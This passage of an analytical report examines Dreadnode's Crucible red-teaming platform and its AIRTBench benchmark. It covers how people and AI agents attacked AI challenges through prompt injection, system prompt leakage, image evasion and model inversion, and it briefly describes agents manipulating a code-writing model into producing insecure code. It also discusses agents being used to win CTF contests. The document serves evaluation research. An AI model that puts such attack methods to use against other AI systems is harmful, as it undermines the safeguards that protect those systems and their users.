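The median user made 18 attempts across two challenges, and 41 percent of users never solved anything. One user made 37,698 attempts, almost 18 percent of the total. This user's activity therefore strongly affects per-attempt figures but has little effect on per-pair figures, since one user can contribute at most 30 of the 6,627 pairs.

Users were also concentrated in two countries. Mulla and colleagues traced 598 users to Singapore and 559 to the United States, together about two-thirds of the total. The Singapore AI CTF, held during the study period, probably explains the high number from Singapore. About 13 percent of sessions from Singapore ended in a solve, compared with 25 percent of those from the United States. The lower rate may be due to beginners drawn by the contest or to harder challenges, so it is weak evidence about national skill.

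The country figures are also incomplete. The ten most active countries account for about 8,400 of the 19,823 sessions, and the tenth, Germany, had only 77. No country outside the top ten could have had more than that, so the remaining sessions would have to come from at least 149 other countries. The researchers must have left out some of the data or counted sessions differently here.

The logs are good evidence of what contest players and curious visitors did with these targets. They are weaker evidence about professional red teams, who are paid to keep trying after repeated failures, or about criminals, who would not usually be given a description of the goal and starter code.

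### Later research and the raw logs

No one outside Dreadnode appears to have replicated the analysis or published a detailed criticism of it. Later research has mostly compared people with AI systems that devise attacks themselves. *GPT-Red* (2026), for example, compares an attacking model from OpenAI with human red-teamers on tasks from a Gray Swan contest. It reports state-of-the-art results for the model but cautions that this doesn't make it better than people in general. The model is a stronger form of automation than most of what Crucible's users probably had in 2024, so its success does not confirm the earlier figures.

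Checking those figures would require the logs, which do not seem to be public. Dreadnode had two public datasets on Hugging Face in June 2026, one from its agent benchmark and one from Generative Red Team 2. Dreadnode's *Adversarial datasets* describes a separate library of existing public data and goals for attackers, not records of Crucible's players.

The organizers of the LLMail-Inject contest published such records, releasing all 461,640 submissions, including repeats, and marking the level each one targeted. With similar data from Crucible, outsiders could relabel the sessions and compare people who tried equally hard. For now, only Dreadnode can find out how much of the 22-point gap is due to automation.

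## How well do AI agents solve Crucible's challenges?

The automation in Crucible's logs was mostly scripts that people had written. In AIRTBench, the benchmark Dreadnode published in June 2025, a language model reads the challenge, devises the attack, writes the code and submits the flag itself. Dawson and colleagues tested 12 models on 70 challenges, and the best, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 43. All 12 models came out by May 2025, so the scores reflect the AI of early 2025.

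### How an agent plays

An agent gets the same task description and starter notebook as a human player. The harness, the code around the model, runs the notebook in a container with common data science libraries installed. The model writes Python between two markers, and the harness runs it and returns the output. The code might send a message to the challenge, alter an image or train a small model. Once a flag appears in the output, the model has to recognize and submit it.

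A run ended when Crucible accepted a flag or after 100 steps, and the agents were not allowed to give up. Each model normally had ten runs at each challenge, but GPT-4.5 averaged 5.2 because OpenAI withdrew it during the study.

The models submitted 73,182 wrong flags, including 803 in a single run. Many were made up, and one from Gemini 2.0 Flash was a complaint about the platform's rate limit. Guessing did not inflate the scores, because Crucible's signed flags are practically impossible to guess.

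### Solving a challenge once and solving it reliably

Dawson and colleagues report two measures. The suite success rate is the share of challenges that a model solved in at least one run, which was 61.4 percent for Claude. The overall success rate is the share of all runs that succeeded, which was 46.9 percent for Claude, or 328 of 700. Claude was fairly reliable on the 43 challenges it solved at least once, succeeding in 76 percent of those runs and solving 22 of the challenges every time.

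The suite success rate rises with the number of runs. A model with a 5 percent chance of solving a challenge in one run has a 40 percent chance of solving it at least once in ten runs, but only a 23 percent chance in five. This probably explains why GPT-4.5 solved fewer challenges than Gemini 2.5 Pro even though a larger share of its runs succeeded.

| Model | Challenges solved | All runs | Easy | Medium | Hard |
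|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 43 | 46.9% | 65.1% | 31.7% | 14.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39 | 34.3% | 53.8% | 16.5% | 3.0% |
| GPT-4.5 | 34 | 36.9% | 55.0% | 23.6% | 2.0% |
| o3-mini | 33 | 28.4% | 42.4% | 18.3% | 0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 29 | 26.9% | 40.0% | 17.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 24 | 20.3% | 33.0% | 8.7% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7 | 1.0% | 1.4% | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
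| **All 12 models** | **46** | **20.5%** | **31.7%** | **10.7%** | **1.8%** |

The other 11 models together solved only three challenges that Claude did not. No model solved the remaining 24.

The top four models were all proprietary, but open-source models were not as far behind as Dawson and colleagues conclude. They name Llama 4 Scout as the best "truly open-source" model, yet they also list DeepSeek R1 as open, and R1 solved more challenges than the proprietary GPT-4o.

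Dreadnode's difficulty ratings predict the average results well but are less reliable for individual challenges. Of the 21 successful runs on hard challenges, 14 came from one called "pickle", which Claude solved nine times out of ten. Seven of the ten hard challenges were not solved by any model, nor were four of the easy ones, including "arrayz1".

Results also varied by type of attack. The last column below is a simple average of the 12 models' rates.

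| Category | Challenges | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | All 12 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 20 | 62.0% | 31.4% |
| Prompt injection with retrieval | 5 | 60.0% | 28.0% |
| Evasion (images) | 8 | 47.5% | 21.6% |
| Data analysis | 14 | 33.6% | 14.4% |
| Model inversion | 5 | 32.0% | 5.3% |
| System exploitation | 5 | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| System prompt leakage | 3 | 0% | 0.6% |

The six best models averaged 49 percent on prompt injection, a figure that Dawson and colleagues mistakenly give as the average "across all models". Claude reached 32 percent on inversion, although they say that even the best performers stayed below 26 percent on inversion and exploitation. The ranking of the categories is still clear. Models did best where they could attack another language model by writing to it, except, surprisingly, on system prompt leakage. Dreadnode rates all three leakage challenges as easy,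 and between 22 and 31 percent of people solved them, but the 12 models had only two successful runs.

### Turtle and the brig challenges

In "turtle", the target is a model that writes small drawing programs, and the player has to get it to write code with a particular kind of security hole. Only four of the 69 people (6 percent) who tried it succeeded. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout each solved it in one run out of ten.

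Claude needed 30 steps and tried at least 15 kinds of attack. Gemini needed 41 steps and gave the target increasingly strict instructions about its output. Llama took only six, presenting its request as a security improvement. Dawson and colleagues call these approaches social engineering and count them among the abilities an autonomous attacker needs. But in *Do LLM Agents Have AI Red Team Capabilities?*, a blog post about the benchmark, Dawson (2025) calls the persuasion "somewhat moot" because the challenge only analyzes code, and says it might even show that the models had misunderstood the task.

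One success in ten runs is very little evidence about a model's ability, because it is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. Dawson and colleagues suggest that Llama may have a specialized skill that its poor overall score hides, but the success could just as easily have been luck. Llama solved six other challenges, also once each.

No model solved the system-command challenges "brig1" and "brig2", although five of 90 people solved brig1 and two of 39 solved brig2. Dawson and colleagues call them examples of "currently impossible tasks" for AI. The contrast with turtle is weaker than it looks, because the 12 models together had about 115 runs at each challenge and solved turtle only three times. If each of three successes were equally likely to fall on turtle or brig1, all three would fall on turtle one time in eight.

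### Are agents really 5,000 times faster?

Dawson and colleagues say that agents were more than 5,000 times as fast as people on hard challenges. They don't show the calculation, but turtle is the only hard challenge for which they give human times, so the claim must be based on that challenge.

People took an average of 1,296.5 hours to solve turtle, about 8,700 times as long as Claude's successful run of 8.9 minutes. The ratio is about 4,200 for Gemini's 18.4 minutes and about 259,000 for Llama's 0.3 minutes. These ratios can support the claim, but the human and AI times measure different things.

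The benchmark paper doesn't define human time, but its figures almost certainly include breaks, as those of Mulla and colleagues did in the earlier study. The average for turtle is 54 days, which is too long for anyone to have worked without stopping. The average for the beginners' challenge "bear4" is 41.6 hours, which makes Claude about 4,200 times as fast there too. Because bear4 is so easy, that ratio mostly reflects the time people spent away from the challenge.

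The human averages are also inconsistent. Dreadnode gives two averages for "pieceofcake", and Claude was 75 times as fast as humans by one and almost 1,900 times as fast by the other. On "whatistheflag4", Claude took 5.2 minutes, which was longer than the median manual solve in the earlier study.

A second problem is that the agents' times count only successful runs, while a person's time includes every failed idea. Claude solved turtle in one of ten runs. Dawson and colleagues don't report how long the failed runs took, but at the pace of the successful one, a failed run of 100 steps would take about 30 minutes. All ten runs would then take about 4.6 hours, and the ratio would fall from 8,700 to about 280.

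Even that figure includes time people spent on breaks. If the four people who solved turtle each worked on it for 20 hours, Claude would have been about four times as fast. No one has published their actual working time, so the true ratio is unknown. Agents do have an advantage because someone can start ten runs at once and collect the flag from whichever succeeds first.

Dawson and colleagues add that agents had success rates comparable to people's, which is roughly true of the best two models. Across the 27 challenges with human figures, the average solve rate was 45 percent for people, 47 percent for Claude's runs and 44 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro's. GPT-4.5 and o3-mini reached only about 31 percent. The differences were much larger on some individual challenges. Claude solved whatistheflag4 in every run, compared with 56 percent of people, but never solved puppeteer4, which 60 percent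 of people solved.

### What else the scores measure

An agent's score depends on its harness as well as its model. Dawson and colleagues acknowledge this and offer their harness as a baseline, without claiming that models perform their best with it.

The format for running code was a particular obstacle, because the code might not run if a model mismatched the markers around its Python. Qwen 32B made such errors in 697 of its 700 runs, so its two solved challenges are almost no guide to its ability to attack AI systems. A more forgiving harness might have produced a different score. But these errors don't fully explain the differences between models. Gemini 1.5 Pro made them in 81 percent of its runs and still solved 22 challenges, while Llama 3.3 70B made them in only 18 percent and solved none.

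Crucible also limited how quickly agents could send requests. Gemini 2.5 Pro hit the limit in 38 percent of its runs and Claude in 16 percent. Dawson and colleagues defend the limit as realistic because live systems also limit requests. That is reasonable for a test of attackers, but the benchmark therefore partly measures how well a model paces its requests.

According to Dawson, successful runs cost $0.89 on average and failed runs cost $8.91, because models don't recognize when an approach is hopeless. But the harness didn't let models give up, which affects the cost figures and means the benchmark can't show whether they would have stopped on their own.

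Costs also varied widely between models. GPT-4.5 cost $234 per solved run and Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.80, partly because Gemini's successes were mostly on easier challenges. At least one cost figure looks wrong. DeepSeek R1's $24.90 per solved run is based on 137 successes, but the main results list 188, which would lower it to about $18.

Some successes on popular challenges may be due more to memory or a web search than to skill. The notebook had internet access, and solutions to some of the challenges are public, so an agent could have looked one up, or its model could have learned it in training. Dawson and colleagues do not report checking for either. There is some evidence against widespread copying, because no model solved either of the Granny challenges, even though Mulla had explained solutions to the 2023 versions in a video.

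### Newer models

No one seems to have published AIRTBench scores for newer models, although Dawson and colleagues invited requests to test them. AI developers don't appear to use the benchmark in their system cards, the reports on testing that accompany new models. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* says that research has shown agents solving "the majority" of challenges like Crucible's. If this refers to AIRTBench, only two of the 12 models solved a majority, and only when one success in ten runs counted as solving a challenge.

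Judging by results on other tests, the scores must have become outdated quickly. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that the best results on Cybench, a benchmark of conventional hacking challenges, rose from 10 percent in early 2024 to 82 percent in November 2025. Most of the increase came in the second half of 2025, after AIRTBench appeared. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that in September 2026 the OpenAI model solved 20 of the 22 challenges in another suite at least once. It also found and exploited previously unknown vulnerabilities in real software, but failed to solve most of the medium and hard tasks on real systems.

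These tests involve little of the image evasion or model inversion found on Crucible, so they can't predict an AIRTBench score. Current models would still very probably solve many more of the 70 challenges than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, but a high score might no longer mean much. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), David Slater, co-founder of the red-teaming company Armadin, says staged challenges test only "the most bare bones fundamentals" and reveal little about what a model could do in a real environment.

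Dreadnode has moved from testing agents to supplying one. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes the agent, which can use more than 45 attacks and 450 ways of transforming a prompt, such as translating or encoding it. In the paper's case study, one operator used the agent against Llama 4 Scout, the model that had solved turtle as an attacker. The operator ran 674 attacks in about three hours, with a success rate of about 85 percent.

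The 85 percent is not comparable with Claude's 46.9 percent in AIRTBench, because a language model judged whether each attack had worked, whereas AIRTBench required a flag. The target was also a single open model that was already a year old. Dheekonda and colleagues say that their agent reduces weeks of work to hours, mainly the work of assembling and rebuilding attack code by hand. This claim is more modest than the one about turtle because it concerns an operator's preparation, not the time needed to find a weakness.

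### Have agents ruined capture the flag?

If agents can collect flags, a contest's ranking may no longer show which people are skilled. In *The CTF scene is dead*, Kabir (2026) argues that this has already happened to open online contests. Kabir won Australia's largest CTF several times and played for a leading international team until the end of 2025.

According to Kabir, GPT-4 could solve many medium-difficulty challenges, but the hard ones still determined who won contests. After Claude Opus 4.5 came out in late 2025, a team could start one agent per challenge, wait an hour and work only on the challenges the agents hadn't solved. Kabir says GPT-5.5 made contests "pay-to-win" because a team that can afford more agents finds more flags.

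Results from BSidesSF, a security conference in San Francisco, fit this account. Include Security reports that only the winning team came close to solving every challenge in the conference's 2025 CTF. In 2026, 16 teams solved every challenge, and even the hardest had 25 solves.

Kabir also answers several common defenses of the format. One is that AI still can't solve everything at elite finals such as DEF CON's, but Kabir replies that agents can solve the easier qualifiers through which teams reach those finals. Kabir also rejects the comparison to chess engines, which made chess players better, because players may not use an engine during a match, while organizers of open online CTFs have no practical way to enforce a similar ban. Kabir recommends that beginners use training platforms, where they have less reason to cheat because the aim is to learn.

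Crucible was always partly a training platform, and a player who solves bear4 by hand still learns as much as before. But the ranking loses its value, and it was already vulnerable in early 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved bear4 in all ten runs.

OtterSec, a security company, agrees that organizers can't keep ahead of agents by writing harder challenges, but it blames the "Jeopardy" format. In that format, teams choose from a board of separate challenges, and each one is either solved or unsolved. If OtterSec is right, contests could still test people in a format that rewards doing better than an opponent. The argument is plausible, but agents could learn to play other formats too.

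AI Village's *HalCTF* describes a contest for DEF CON 34 in August 2026 that let agents compete openly. Teams of up to five people submitted agents and could not interact with the targets directly. All the agents used the same central model service, so better hardware gave a team no advantage. Some challenges were worth fewer points as more teams solved them, which rewarded speed.

This removes the pretense Kabir objects to, and the shared service should reduce the advantage of wealthy teams. Kabir doubts such contests measure even AI skill very well, because much of the code for running teams of agents is already freely available. HalCTF's results could help settle this by showing how far apart agents finish when they use the same models, but none appear to be public.
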